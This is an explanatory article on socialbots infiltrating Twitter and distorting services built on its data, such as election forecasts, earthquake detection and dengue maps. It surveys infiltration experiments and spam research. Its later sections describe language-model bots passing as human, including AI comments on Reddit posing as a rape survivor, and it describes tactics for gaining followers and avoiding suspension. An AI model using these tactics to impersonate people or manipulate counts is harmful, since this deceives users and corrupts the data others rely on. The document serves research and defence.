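# Socialbots on Twitter as a threat to systems that gather data from the platform

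## What are socialbots, and which systems rely on Twitter data?

Twitter is a social network where people publish short messages. It opened in 2006, and its owner renamed it X in July 2023, though "Twitter" is still the usual name for the platform before then. Because most of the messages are public and many appear within seconds of the events they describe, researchers, companies and public agencies have used them as data, for instance to forecast elections or detect earthquakes.

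A socialbot is an account run by software and made to look like an ordinary person. Anyone who controls enough socialbots can add invented opinions and sightings to the messages that Twitter-based systems measure. *Reverse Engineering Socialbot Infiltration Strategies in Twitter* (Freitas, Ghosh and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of undecided voters who consult a service that summarises Twitter opinion about a political candidate. Someone who wants the candidate to lose could run fake accounts that post complaints, making the summary more negative even though no voter has changed their mind.

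That example contains two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that bots can infiltrate the network, which means staying on it and gaining followers, replies and reposts from real users. Researchers have tested this directly by building bots and releasing them. The second is that this infiltration changes a service's output. Successful infiltration does not establish that, because the service may discard what the bots write, or there may be too few bots to change the figure.

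### Posts, follows and the ways to collect them

Messages on the platform are called posts (formerly tweets). Most users can write up to 280 characters per post, up from 140 before 2017. Following an account adds its posts to the follower's feed. Users can repost someone else's post to share it with their own followers, and they can also like a post, reply to it or mention another account by name. The platform publishes a list of trends, the words and phrases whose use is rising fastest. Follower and repost counts are usually visible to everyone, so outsiders can also use them as data.

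Outside programs read all this through an API (application programming interface), which returns posts in a form that software can process, with the author, the time and sometimes a location attached. A service can collect posts in three main ways:

- With a keyword filter, it submits words and receives the posts that contain them, either as they appear or from the past.
- With the sample stream, it received a supposedly random 1% of all tweets, which Twitter gave away free. Freitas and colleagues put the total at more than 500 million tweets a day, so the sample came to about 5 million. (Researchers later found that the selection was open to manipulation.)
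- With account lookup, it names particular accounts and receives their profiles and their posts.

How a service collects Twitter data determines what a bot must do to be included. A keyword filter picks up any account that uses the right word. The sample stream included accounts roughly in proportion to how much they posted. Account lookup is the hardest for a bot to get into, because the service must first have put the bot on its list.

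### What the services count

A data-gathering service is any system that collects posts and turns them into a result, such as a forecast, an alert, a ranking, a study or, more recently, a chatbot's answer. The best-known early examples come from research papers, and they often counted simple things.

In *Predicting Elections with Twitter* (2010), Andranik Tumasjan and colleagues gathered about 100,000 tweets that named a German party or one of its leading politicians in the weeks before the 2009 federal election. Each party's share of the mentions differed from its share of the vote by less than two percentage points on average. The researchers counted mentions whether they were praise or insults, and included repeated mentions from the same account.

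Takeshi Sakaki and colleagues treated Twitter users in Japan as earthquake sensors in *Earthquake Shakes Twitter Users* (2010). Their system searched for words such as "earthquake" and "shaking", and a trained classifier threw out tweets that did not describe a quake in progress. A statistical model then estimated the probability of an earthquake from the number and timing of the remaining reports. The model treats the reports as independent, which is why a small number of them can justify high confidence. If one report in three is false, ten independent reports will all be false only about once in 59,000 cases, but one person who controls ten accounts could post ten false reports at once.

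In *Dengue Surveillance Based on a Computational Model of Spatio-Temporal Locality of Twitter* (2011), Janaína Gomide and colleagues collected Brazilian tweets that mentioned dengue, a fever spread by mosquitoes. They separated people's reports of their own illness from jokes, news and health campaigns, then counted those reports by place and week. The counts closely followed the official case figures. Fabrício Benevenuto and Adriano Veloso, who helped build this service, later worked with Freitas on the socialbot study that warned of the threat to such services.

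Some systems try to predict the stock market from tweets that users did not write to report on it. In *Twitter Mood Predicts the Stock Market* (2011), Johan Bollen, Huina Mao and Xiaojun Zeng took tweets containing phrases such as "I feel", scored their words for moods such as calm, and compared the daily scores with the Dow Jones share index. Brand monitoring uses tweets more directly. In *Twitter Power* (2009), Bernard Jansen and colleagues counted tweets that named a brand and sorted them into favourable and unfavourable. Companies have sold similar measures ever since.

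All five systems count posts and then draw a conclusion about people, or about something people have noticed. Socialbots undermine the assumption behind these conclusions, which is that a real person is behind each account and wrote what they meant.

### Accounts that resemble socialbots

Freitas and colleagues define socialbots as automated accounts that mimic real users. Many automated accounts deceive nobody and so are not socialbots. X allows bots that post weather, share prices or earthquake alerts if the account carries an "Automated" label, names its operator in its profile and links to an account that a human manages. It forbids bots that pose as people. Posts from a declared bot can still end up in a service's data, for example when the service collects posts containing the word "earthquake", but the label makes them easy to remove.

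People run other false accounts manually. A paid worker who posts under several invented names does the same damage as a socialbot, but costs more per account and lacks the mechanical regularity that gives many bots away. A hijacked account belonged to a real person until somebody else took control of it, so it has a real history and real followers, and checking its past will reveal nothing wrong.

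These categories overlap in practice. Freitas and colleagues mention earlier work on "cyborgs", users who let software do some of their posting, and control of an account can pass from a person to a program and back. This is one reason estimates of the share of bots on Twitter vary so widely.

### From post to result

Someone who wants a dengue map to show an outbreak in a city that has none must get a false report through six stages.

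1. *Posting.* An account publishes a claim to have the fever. The bot enters here.
2. *Platform filtering.* Twitter or X suspends some of the accounts it takes to be fake. The others carry on.
3. *Collection.* The service fetches posts with the word "dengue". The bot's post comes along if it contains the word and (for a map) a location.
4. *Cleaning.* The service drops duplicates, advertisements and jokes, and perhaps accounts that look automated. A post that reads like a sick person's complaint can pass a check of its text.
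5. *Aggregation.* The service turns the surviving posts into a number for each city and week. One more post matters a great deal in a town with four reports and hardly at all in one with four thousand.
6. *Output.* The map changes colour, or it does not.

Bot posts present after the third stage are contamination, but contamination alone does not show that anything went wrong at the sixth and final stage. Much of the confusion about this subject comes from treating evidence about the early stages as evidence about the final one.

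Bots can also reach these systems indirectly. When a real user reposts or repeats a bot's claim, the claim enters again at the first stage from a genuine account, so a bot detector is not designed to filter it out. At the fifth stage, some services give more weight to accounts with many followers or to posts with many reposts, so a bot that has gained followers counts for more than a new account. Infiltration is therefore useful to an attacker even where a single keyword is enough to get a post collected.

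### What the attacker can and cannot do

The attacker in this setting can do what an ordinary user can, but uses software to do it at scale. This includes opening accounts, filling in profiles, posting, reposting, liking, replying and following. The attacker can also buy accounts, as Freitas and colleagues pointed to services that sold socialbots in 2014. The attacker can read public posts to learn how real people write about a topic, and can often read the service's method in a published paper.

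These powers exclude breaking into the service, since anyone who could edit its database would not need bots. The attacker cannot change the service's keywords or see which posts remain after cleaning, and has to judge success from what the service publishes.

Posting through X's official API is cheap. X's July 2026 price list charged $0.015 to create a post, or $0.20 if it contained a link, so ten thousand posts without links cost $150. An operator can avoid this fee by automating a web browser instead, but risks a permanent ban.

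### Who can still collect posts, and on what terms

The services described above developed when data was free or nearly free. According to Boutopoulou's *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (2026), that ended in 2023, when the platform withdrew its free API for academic researchers. Some limited free access remained. OpenTweet (2026), a company that sells posting tools, reports that X closed its free tier to new projects only on 6 February 2026.

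For a time, paying customers chose between flat monthly plans at $200 and $5,000. Duong (2026), in *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*, dates the change in X's terms to 28 April 2026. X now charges pay-per-use customers $0.005 for each post read and $0.010 for each user profile, and caps them at 3 million posts a month. A study the size of Tumasjan's would cost about $500 in posts, which many university departments could afford. But a single day of the old sample stream, at 5 million tweets, would exceed the monthly cap, and reaching the cap costs $15,000.

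X charges for each new post that a filtered stream delivers, according to its *How billing works*, so a service pays for fake posts as well as real ones. Inspecting the accounts behind those posts costs extra, since a profile is twice the price of a post. A service that needs only a total can pay X a cent or less for a count of matching posts, but the count doesn't identify the authors, so the service can't inspect their accounts.

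X describes pay-per-use as suitable for hobbyists, prototypes and applications with few users. It directs everyone else to an Enterprise contract, which has no cap and is priced individually for each customer. Government users need an Enterprise contract whatever their volume. Some Enterprise customers resell the data they collect. One is Circleboom, for which Akdogan (2026) wrote *X API Pay Per Use*. Circleboom offers between about 22,000 and 28,500 posts for $100, while X supplies 20,000 for the same price. Public bodies have also used the data, and X's *Restricted use cases* cites the US Geological Survey's tracking of earthquakes as a good example. The typical collector in 2026 is therefore more likely to be a business with a contract than a doctoral student.

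X's rules forbid collecting posts without the API. TechRadar's *Twitter's Terms of Service now bans AI data scraping* (2023) reports that X banned all scraping (using a program to copy posts from its web pages) without written consent from 29 September 2023. A year later, X added a clause that makes users liable for $15,000 if they view more than a million posts in a day in breach of the terms. The Knight Institute (2024), a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, objected to the clause, which was still there in October 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *X Terms of Service*, an entry in a tracker of company terms. X also bars developers from training large AI models on its posts, but exempts its own chatbot, Grok. Vidonne (2025), in *X ban using its content or API to fine-tune or train*, dates this ban to 4 June 2025.

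X's restricted use cases forbid developers to infer an individual user's health or political beliefs, but permit aggregate analysis that stores no personal data, which can include a dengue map or an election forecast. Studying the bots themselves is harder because undeclared bots break X's policies, and developers need X's written agreement to publish findings about behaviour that does so. X can also require developers to delete posts within 24 hours once it has removed them from the platform, so they can lose the evidence soon after X acts against an account.

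Researchers in Europe may get easier terms. The Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, entitles eligible researchers to public data so that they can study risks to society. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under this law, including €40 million for failures in researcher access (Bekavac and Palmieri, *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, 2026). X has since promised to give eligible researchers free access and lift its contractual ban on their scraping (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). It has until about mid-January 2027 to do so. Bekavac and Palmieri point out that X has not defined the "appropriate volumes" of data it promised, and that it could still block scrapers by technical means.

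## How does a socialbot differ from a spammer?

Spam is unwanted bulk messaging meant to make its recipients click, buy or give away something valuable, such as a password. A spammer who advertises diet pills from a thousand Twitter accounts earns nothing unless somebody follows the link, but someone who runs socialbots to make a mayor look unpopular doesn't need clicks. If a bot posts that the buses are late again while the mayor is on holiday, its operator succeeds as soon as a service that collects tweets counts the post as a complaint.

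In their pure forms, the two differ on five points:

| | Spammer | Socialbot operator |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | A click, a sale or a stolen password | Other users' trust, and a changed count |
| Victim | The person who receives the message | Whoever relies on a total that includes it |
| Content | Links and sales talk | Ordinary conversation |
| Position in the network | Mostly ignored | Followed by real users |
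| Measure of harm | Clicks and money lost to fraud | Error in a service's result |

Researchers who studied Twitter spam chose measures suited to spammers. Those measures are little help in identifying a bot that posts harmless text about a candidate.

### Links and clicks

In *@spam*, Grier, Thomas and colleagues (2010) collected more than 200 million tweets containing links over one month from January 2010. Their software followed 25 million links to their final pages and checked those pages against three blacklists of sites known for malicious software, password theft or junk email. About 2 million links, or 8%, matched. The researchers also opened a random sample of links themselves and judged 26% to be spam, so the blacklists had missed most of the spam.

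They measured the spammers' success in clicks, using counts from the link-shortening service Bitly for about 245,000 of the spam links. Of these, 97.7% had received no clicks, while the rest had received more than 1.6 million between them. They divided a link's clicks by the number of times it could have appeared in front of a follower, which gave an average rate of 0.13%. Earlier research had put the rate for spam email at 0.003% to 0.006%, so Twitter spam did at least twenty times better by this rough estimate.

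A spammer fails if nobody clicks the link, but a socialbot's tweet still adds to the total of a service that counts tweets on a topic. Repeating a tweet also seems to have gained spammers little. Among the links that got clicks, the number of times spammers had tweeted a link was only weakly correlated with its clicks (0.28), while the number of followers was strongly correlated with them (0.74). In the German election forecast, however, every repeat would have raised a party's share.

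Grier and colleagues looked for spam only in tweets with links, so they would have missed a bot that complained about a candidate without linking to anything. If the bot had linked to a newspaper article, the blacklists they used would not have flagged the link.

Later work also measured spam by clicks. Bell (2019), in *Catch Me (On Time) If You Can*, found 1,126 tweets containing blacklisted Bitly links that had received 991,012 clicks in total. That is a serious threat to the people who clicked, but 1,126 tweets would have been only about 1% of the 100,000 in the German study. A small amount of spam can defraud many people while barely changing a count of tweets, and a large number of harmless-looking posts can change the count substantially without defrauding anyone.

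X's posting fees, about thirteen times higher for a post with a link, now fall much more heavily on spam than on chat.

### Decoys and followers

Another way to find spammers is to wait for them to make contact. Lee, Eoff and Caverlee (2011), in *Seven Months with the Devils*, ran 60 decoy accounts on Twitter and recorded about 36,000 accounts that followed or messaged them. The decoys posted random messages and did nothing to make friends, so the researchers reasoned that an honest user would have no reason to contact them.

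The researchers called these accounts "content polluters". Twitter eventually suspended only 23% of the 23,869 they examined, so many of the others might have been innocent. To check, the researchers grouped the accounts by behaviour and inspected the groups. Some accounts posted the same advertisement repeatedly. Others inserted strangers' usernames into near-identical tweets so that the strangers would see them, or mixed promotion with greetings and thanks. The "friend infiltrators" most resembled socialbots. They had ordinary-looking profiles and followed many people, some of whom followed back out of courtesy. Once these accounts had a large audience, they began to post advertisements or pornography.

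Decoys can catch an account that has never posted a link, so they come closer than blacklists to detecting socialbots. But they work best on accounts that approach strangers indiscriminately. A bot that follows a chosen list of undecided voters will not approach a decoy unless the decoy is on the list. The accounts that Lee's team caught were also still selling things: they averaged 0.65 links per tweet, against 0.21 for ordinary users.

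However, they had an average of 2,163 followers each. This seems to contradict *Suspended Accounts in Retrospect* (Thomas, Grier and colleagues, 2011), which examined 1.1 million accounts that Twitter had suspended over seven months. In that study, 89% of the spam accounts had fewer than ten followers, and under 9% had formed ties with regular users. The most likely explanation is that Thomas and colleagues studied spammers that Twitter had caught, while most of the accounts in the other study had escaped suspension.

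Spammers can also gain an audience by hijacking accounts, which keep their real followers. Grier and colleagues estimated that up to 80% of the accounts that sent spam in their data were hijacked. "Mostly ignored" is therefore a fair description of the spammers that Twitter suspends quickly, but not of spammers in general.

### The market in false accounts

Spammers and socialbot operators both need accounts, and they can buy them from the same sellers. For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought 121,027 Twitter accounts from 27 merchants over ten months, with Twitter's permission. The median price was four cents. Some merchants advertised "pre-aged" accounts, already months old, because Twitter was slower to suspend an older account on weak evidence.

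The researchers then looked for patterns in how the merchants had named and registered the accounts, and used those patterns to find several million more. During typical periods, the merchants had created 10–20% of the accounts Twitter later suspended for spam. They earned an estimated $127,000 to $459,000 from a year of sales. Twitter disabled 95% of the accounts the researchers traced to them, and 90% of the accounts in the next orders arrived already suspended. Two weeks later, the share had fallen to 54% because the merchants had begun to restock.

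This study measured harm by suspensions and sales. A socialbot that Twitter never suspends is not counted in the 10–20%, and Twitter had little reason to suspend a quiet account. Its defences reacted mainly to visible abuse, such as a spam link or hundreds of new follows in a short time. It suspended only 8% of the purchased accounts that stayed idle.

Spam research generally overlooks socialbots, but the registration patterns are a partial exception. Because they do not depend on what an account posts, they could expose a socialbot account that came from one of these merchants. They would show that the account was fake, but not what its operator wanted or whether it had changed any service's results.

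### Studying spam as a defender or as an attacker

Freitas and colleagues divide spam research by whose position the researchers take. Most researchers take the defender's position, gathering accounts or messages they believe to be spam and looking for features that separate them from honest ones, usually to build a filter.

A smaller group of researchers takes the spammer's position and tries to reconstruct the methods used. Most of this work concerned email and web pages. Pitsillidis and colleagues, for example, ran spam-sending programs in a controlled environment and worked out the template behind the emails they produced. A filter can use such a template to recognise new messages.

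Freitas and colleagues took the attacker's side because they knew of no study that had analysed Twitter bots' strategies in this way, and they expected the results to help defenders. This approach also has a statistical advantage. Defenders start with accounts that a blacklist, decoy, suspension or similar means has already exposed, so they cannot tell from their data how many others escaped. Researchers who build their own bots know that every one is false, so they can count how many survive and record how real users respond.

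This method tests only the bots that the researchers thought of building, which may be cruder or more sophisticated than those of real attackers. Ethics also limit what the researchers can do. Freitas's team posted nothing malicious and deleted its bots after a month, so its experiment could measure infiltration but not the damage that an attacker might do afterwards.

The two sides also overlap. In *A Taste of Tweets*, Yang, Zhang and Gu used decoys, a defender's tool, to reconstruct how spammers choose their targets. Researchers in the 2013 market study bought accounts as a spammer would, then helped Twitter disable them. Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers had already released bots on Twitter. Their new contribution was to compare bot strategies systematically.

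### Where the distinction breaks down

Freitas and colleagues call socialbots "a particular form" of spam, in which spammers gain influence and trust before spreading misinformation or manipulating opinion. They add that socialbots can carry out phishing and other familiar attacks.

The difference depends partly on how "spam" is defined. If it covers every abuse of a social network by false accounts, a socialbot is a kind of spammer. If it means messages that try to get something out of the recipient, a bot that only complains about the mayor is not a spammer.

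Friend infiltrators are harder to classify, whatever definitions are used, because they behave like socialbots while they gather followers and like spammers once they have them. Someone who examined such an account in the first period could not tell whether it would later send spam, and its operator may not have decided. The same account could also post an opinion and an advertisement an hour apart.

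Accounts from the spam market can also be used for politics. After Russia's disputed parliamentary election in December 2011, 25,860 false accounts posted 440,793 tweets under 20 hashtags that people were using to discuss the result and the protests. Thomas, Grier and Paxson, in *Adapting Social Spam Infrastructure for Political Censorship*, concluded that the operator had probably bought the accounts from a seller who supplied spammers. The tweets mixed gibberish with partisan jeers, apparently to bury the real discussion. The researchers wrote that the accounts "do not fit with traditional views of spam", but still called them spam accounts.

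Those accounts fit neither column of the table. They had a political aim but posted in bulk like spammers, and Twitter's spam detection caught most of them. A typical account had 122 followers, but this doesn't show successful infiltration, because typically 85% of an account's followers were other bots in the same operation. The accounts still produced a lot of contamination. The real users who joined the discussion posted 876,774 tweets over the same two days, so a third of the combined total came from bots.

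Ordinary spam also contaminates data, though spammers don't intend it to. Grier and colleagues found spammers adding popular hashtags to their advertisements, including one for Haiti in the weeks after the January 2010 earthquake there. A service that measured public reaction to the earthquake would have collected those advertisements. Cleaning the data can remove many of them, because a sales pitch with a link stands out among messages of grief.

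Spammers and socialbots differ only in degree in their content and their position in the network. Spammers post more links on average, but some post greetings, and some have thousands of followers. The two also have different aims, but the person running an account can change its aim at any time, and outsiders can only infer that aim from the account's behaviour.

Socialbots and spammers differ most clearly in whom they harm and how that harm is measured. A single tweet can defraud a reader and also inflate a service's count, which harms different people. Clicks and losses measure the fraud, but measuring the effect on the service requires comparing its result with what it would have been without the tweet. A spam filter therefore gives an election forecast little protection, because it is designed to detect posts that try to take something from their readers, and a made-up complaint about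 the mayor does not do that.

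## How have researchers tested whether bots can infiltrate a social network?

In a typical infiltration test, researchers let a program run their accounts for a few weeks, then count how many people accept the accounts and how many accounts the platform suspends.

A new follower or an accepted friend request shows that a user accepted the bot, often out of courtesy and sometimes through software that follows back automatically. A reply or repost takes more effort, though people also reply to strangers to insult them or to ask whether they are bots. Some studies also use a commercial influence score such as Klout, which rated accounts from 1 to 100 by an unpublished formula.

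Suspensions measure how well the platform catches bots at the activity level the researchers chose. Platforms have little reason to suspend a quiet account, so a bot's survival is weak evidence of infiltration unless it also wins over some users.

### The Facebook experiment of 2011

The best-known test took place on Facebook, where both people must agree to a friendship. For *The Socialbot Network* (2011), Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues chose the site because they expected it to be difficult to infiltrate. People used it mainly to keep in touch with friends and family they knew offline, and its defensive software, the Facebook Immune System, checked every action for abuse.

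The team used a single program to run 102 bots for eight weeks. Of the bots, 53 posed as women and 49 as men, and all of them posted random quotations as status updates. The bots first befriended one another so that none would look friendless. Each then sent 25 friend requests a day to strangers chosen at random. In total, 5,053 strangers received requests and 976 (19.3%) accepted. The acceptance rate was 22.3% for bots posing as women and 15.9% for those posing as men.

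For the remaining six weeks, the bots approached friends of the people who had already accepted. Of these 3,517 people, 2,079 (59.1%) accepted. Over the whole experiment, the bots sent 8,570 requests and gained 3,055 friends, a success rate of 36%.

The paper is often cited for a different figure, a success rate of "up to 80%". The acceptance rate rose with the number of friends that a bot and its target had in common, and 80% was the highest rate reached. Some later papers dropped the "up to". For example, *People are Strange when you're a Stranger* (Aiello, Deplano and colleagues, 2014) said that 80% of users had accepted a bot's request.

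A mutual friend makes a stranger look like an acquaintance, which probably explains much of the rise in the acceptance rate from 19% to 59%. But the researchers did not assign mutual friends at random, so part of the rise may have other causes. In the first phase, people with many friends were more likely to accept a stranger's request, and they are also more likely to share a friend with a bot. The bots had also acquired real friends by the second phase, which may have made them look more established.

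Each accepted request also exposed private data. The bots could read the email addresses of 71.8% of their 3,055 new friends, up from 2.4% before the requests were accepted, and the phone numbers of 21.1%, up from 0.9%. They also saw more about the friends of those friends, nearly 1.1 million people who had not accepted a request. They could read the birth dates of 53.8% of this group, up from 4.5%.

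Facebook blocked 20 of the 102 bots after users reported them as spam. All 20 posed as women. The researchers saw no sign that the Immune System had detected an organised campaign. In an earlier pilot, Facebook had blocked 14 of 15 bots that neither posted updates nor befriended one another. Doing both seems to have been enough to stop most users from reporting the later bots.

These percentages do not carry over directly to Twitter, where an account can follow almost anyone without permission but may not be followed back. But Boshmaf's team concluded that a system should not assume an account is real just because it has many links to real people, and that conclusion applies to both platforms.

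### Getting Twitter users to respond

Early in 2011 the Web Ecology Project, a group that studied online culture, held a socialbot contest on Twitter. According to Staub (2011), in *Experiments show how good they are at creating human interaction on Net*, its organiser Tim Hwang wanted to know whether bots could reliably change how people connect and talk online. The organisers picked 500 Twitter users who had shown an interest in cats and did not tell them about the contest. Three teams had two weeks to get responses from these users. A team earned one point for each target who followed its lead bot and three points for each reply, mention or repost.

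Wagner, Mitter and colleagues (2012), in *When social bots attack*, give the final scores:

| Lead bot | Mutual follows | Replies, mentions and reposts | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| @JamesMTitus | 107 | 198 | 701 |
| @ninjzz | 99 | 28 | 183 |
| @sarahbalham | 119 | 17 | 170 |

The bot that came last had the most elaborate character. *What Losing a Socialbots Competition Taught Me About Humans & Social Networking* (2011), a blog post by one of its makers, describes the character as a 24-year-old graphic designer from Georgia who lived in London with a small dog. The program chose each day's tweets from 20 scripted days, including one with a bad commute, and was inactive at night. The winning bot followed all 500 targets immediately and posted pictures of cats. In the second week it began asking people random questions and answered their replies with stock phrases such as "sweet".

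The careful bot gained the most mutual follows and the fewest replies, so it would have ranked first in a test that counted only followers. The blogger concluded that asking people questions worked better than being believable. That is plausible, but three bots are too few to separate the effect of the questions from the effects of the cats or the number of tweets. The blogger's team also estimated that more than 80 of the 500 targets were automated, so some of the "infiltrated users" were probably other programs.

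Messias and colleagues (2013) ran two Twitter bots with very basic strategies, and one reached an influence score close to those of some celebrities, as Hosseini Moghaddam, Khademi and Abbaspour (2019) report in *Does Homophily Make Socialbots More Influential?*. *The Art of Social Bots* (Latah, 2019) identifies the scores that the bots manipulated as Klout and Kred. A service that weighted opinions by such a score would have counted the bot's opinions heavily.

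Aiello's team found that a bot could become popular without posting anything. Their account on aNobii, a social network for book lovers, had an empty profile and existed only to collect data. In July 2010 the site began letting users see who had visited their pages, and people started writing to the account. The program went on visiting every profile it could reach about twice a month, with a break of several months in 2011. By the end, the account had received 2,435 public messages from 1,263 people. Only one other user, a well-known writer, had received messages from more people.

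The researchers then tested whether the account could use this popularity to influence people. In November 2011 it sent about 3,000 messages, each suggesting that the recipient connect with a particular user. Within 36 hours, 361 of the recipients had made at least one new connection, and 52% of them had followed the suggestion. This was a success rate of about 6% across all 3,000 messages. The paper reports a rate of 52% because it counts only the recipients who made a new connection.

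Suggestions worked best on people who had already written to the account. Suggestions that matched the recipient's contacts and tastes did at least twice as well as random ones. The site's administrators suspended the account soon afterwards and deleted its messages.

### Choosing targets and using several bots together

An attacker may care more about who follows a bot than about how many people do. Elyashar and colleagues (2013) created a bot for each organisation they wanted to enter and tried to befriend particular employees. According to Latah, they succeeded with 50–70% of them. Hosseini Moghaddam and colleagues add that even people aware of security risks accepted the bots. The same approach could work against a service that collects posts only from listed accounts, such as those of journalists or doctors, because people on the list might repeat the claims of a bot that isn't on it.

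Hosseini Moghaddam's team also tested whether bots do better when they resemble their targets. They built 256 Twitter bots and ran them in two 40-day rounds of 128. The first round compared basic features. Bots that reposted tweets on one subject did better than those that reposted anything popular, and art worked better than sport or politics. The bot's apparent gender made little difference.

In the second round, some bots approached followers of people they were already connected to, which gave them shared connections. Some imitated their targets' tastes by liking or reposting their tweets, or by reposting popular tweets with the same hashtag. The average number of followers at the end was:

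- 80 for bots that used neither kind of similarity
- 80 for bots that imitated tastes only
- 136 for bots that used shared connections only
- 209 for bots that used both

Shared connections helped here, as they had on Facebook, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. The design implies that only four of the 128 bots used neither kind of similarity, so one unusually lucky or unlucky bot could have shifted the baseline considerably. The bots that imitated tastes did so by liking and reposting, which also made them more active, and the researchers acknowledge that this higher activity may account for some of the benefit.

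Twitter suspended none of the 256 bots, whereas it had caught 38 of the 120 in Freitas's earlier experiment. The later bots only followed, liked and reposted. They wrote almost nothing of their own, because the researchers thought computer-generated sentences were too easy to spot.

In *Evidence of Complex Contagion of Information in Social Media* (2017), Mønsted, Sapieżyński and colleagues tested whether several bots working together can persuade people to repeat a message. Their students at the Technical University of Denmark built 39 Twitter bots that posed as people living around San Francisco. Each bot followed 100–200 accounts a day that had few followers or promised to follow back, then unfollowed any that had not followed back within 24 hours. When a local user followed one bot, all the others followed that user. By late 2014 the bots had about 25,000 followers in total, and many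 people followed several of them.

The bots then promoted eight new hashtags, including one that encouraged flu vaccination, and recorded who reposted them. The researchers compared two explanations of the results. In the first, every post has the same independent chance of persuading a user. If a user has a chance *q* of seeing each post and a chance *r* of reposting one they have seen, the probability of a repost after *N* posts is 1 − (1 − *qr*)ᴺ. With *q* at 20% and *r* at 5%, ten posts would give a probability of about 10%, whether they came from one bot or ten.

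In the second explanation, the probability of a repost depends on how many *different* accounts the user has seen promoting the hashtag. It stays low for the first few accounts, rises quickly around a threshold and then levels off. This model fitted the data much better at every value of *q* the researchers tried, even after they penalised it for being more complicated.

Ten bots that each post once may therefore persuade more people than one bot that posts ten times. However, a weakness of the experiment is that users chose how many bots to follow. Someone who follows back eight strangers may repost more in general than someone who follows back one, which could explain part of the pattern.

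### Which users respond to bots?

Two groups of researchers have tried to predict who will respond. Wagner's team used data from the Web Ecology contest, in which 202 of the 500 targets had followed or otherwise interacted with a bot. Many had done so within the first days, perhaps because their accounts followed back automatically. The researchers removed everyone who had responded before day 7, which left 76 people who responded and 298 who did not. (The paper's figures don't quite add up, since it says that 133 people were removed.)

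Researchers calculated 97 features from each person's tweets and connections. The best predictor of whether someone responded to a bot was the number of different people that user interacted with. People who responded to bots also used Twitter more for conversation, wrote more about what they were doing and used more emotional words. The best model was right 71% of the time on a sample with equal numbers of people who did and didn't respond, where guessing would score 50%.

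The real groups were far from equal, so if the model performed as well on all 374 people, it would correctly identify about 53 who responded but wrongly flag about 77 who did not. The researchers also tried to predict *how often* each person would interact with a bot, with little success. They suggested that 76 people may have been too few for 97 features, and warned that their results came from a single topic, cats.

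For *Predicting Susceptibility to Social Bots on Twitter*, Sumner and Wald (2013) asked participants from an earlier personality study whether they would accept an unsolicited tweet in the future, and used 610 of those who agreed. They reused the code of the bot that had won the contest, but gave it the profile of an old lady and replaced the cats with dogs. The bot received 85 replies, including one that suggested it was a bot, and 39 follows. They reported this as a response rate of 20%.

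People with higher Klout scores, more followers or more friends (accounts they followed) were more likely to interact with the bot, as were extraverts, but these relationships were fairly weak. The best model identified 61% of those who interacted and 71% of those who did not. More than half of the people it flagged as likely to interact would have ignored the bot, but a bot's operator could still use the model to avoid many people who might report the account. *Which Users Reply to and Interact with Twitter Social Bots?* (Wald, Khoshgoftaar and colleagues, 2013), based on the same 610 people, found that the most useful predictors differed between replying and interacting in general, although Klout scores helped with both.

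Both studies found that sociable, active users respond most, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they depend heavily on the same program. In the contest, the winning bot produced 198 of the 243 replies, mentions and reposts, and Sumner and Wald ran a modified version of it. The program asked strangers silly questions, which chatty people are probably more likely to answer. A bot that posted alarming health claims might attract different people. The participants in the second study had volunteered, so they may have been more open to strangers than most Twitter users.

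### Tests with language models

The bots described so far copied tweets, followed scripts or chose from stock phrases. A language model can write a new reply to whatever someone has just said. The bots in *Sleeper Social Bots* (2024), for example, ran on GPT-4 Turbo and read about 30 recent posts before deciding what to do. The researchers placed them among people on a private server of Mastodon, a network that resembles Twitter, to test whether the bots could pass as human in political discussions.

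Researchers at the University of Notre Dame had used Mastodon in a similar way for *LLMs Among Us* (Radivojevic, Clark and Brenner, 2024). Participants knew that some accounts were bots but not which ones. They judged correctly only 42% of the time, less than the 50% expected from random guessing. The character given to a bot affected their judgements more than its language model did.

Private servers let researchers ask people what they thought of each account, and the participants know they are in a study. But the researchers bring the people and the bots together, so these experiments cannot show whether a bot could attract an audience on its own or survive a platform's defences.

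A second Notre Dame study, *Social Media Bot Policies* (Radivojevic, McAleer and colleagues, 2024), tested whether X and seven other platforms would detect and stop bots. The researchers opened the accounts by hand, then automated an ordinary web browser, which X forbids, to publish material made by OpenAI's models. They checked the posts from 10 June to 31 July 2024 and concluded that none of the eight platforms had detected and stopped its bot.

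This shows that one automated account could post on X, but it was not a demanding test. The account was called "Test Platforms", and its post was a test message. It did not approach anybody, because the researchers had ruled out interacting with users on ethical grounds, so the study did not measure whether people would accept a bot. Users also had little reason to report the account, and users' reports had exposed the bots on Facebook in 2011.

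For about four months from November 2024, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments in r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users award a "delta" point to a comment that changes their mind. Some of the bots claimed personal experience. One posed as a rape survivor and another as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, a second model first estimated the other person's age, gender and politics from their past posts.

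The researchers' draft paper reported that the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human ones, and that no user had suggested the accounts were AI. The deltas are stronger evidence of infiltration than follower counts, because they show that users publicly credited the bots with changing their minds. However, people visit that forum expecting strangers to challenge their opinions, and X users may be less receptive. On the other hand, all these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and current ones write considerably better.

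### Ethical objections and the researchers' replies

The Zurich experiment became public in April 2025, when the forum's moderators told their members about it and complained to the university. The moderators objected that the researchers had manipulated people without their consent and had broken the forum's rules on AI comments. The researchers replied that they had checked every comment for harm before posting it, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. They also argued that telling users would have made the experiment unrealistic. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish its results.

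Boshmaf and colleagues had earlier made a similar case for secrecy, arguing that realistic experiments with minimal risk are the only reliable way to learn whether an attack would work. Their university's ethics board had approved the study, and they encrypted and anonymised the data and later deleted it. These precautions protected the data after collection, but the team had not asked people for permission to collect it. Those affected included friends of users who had accepted a stranger's request, even if the friends had not accepted one themselves.

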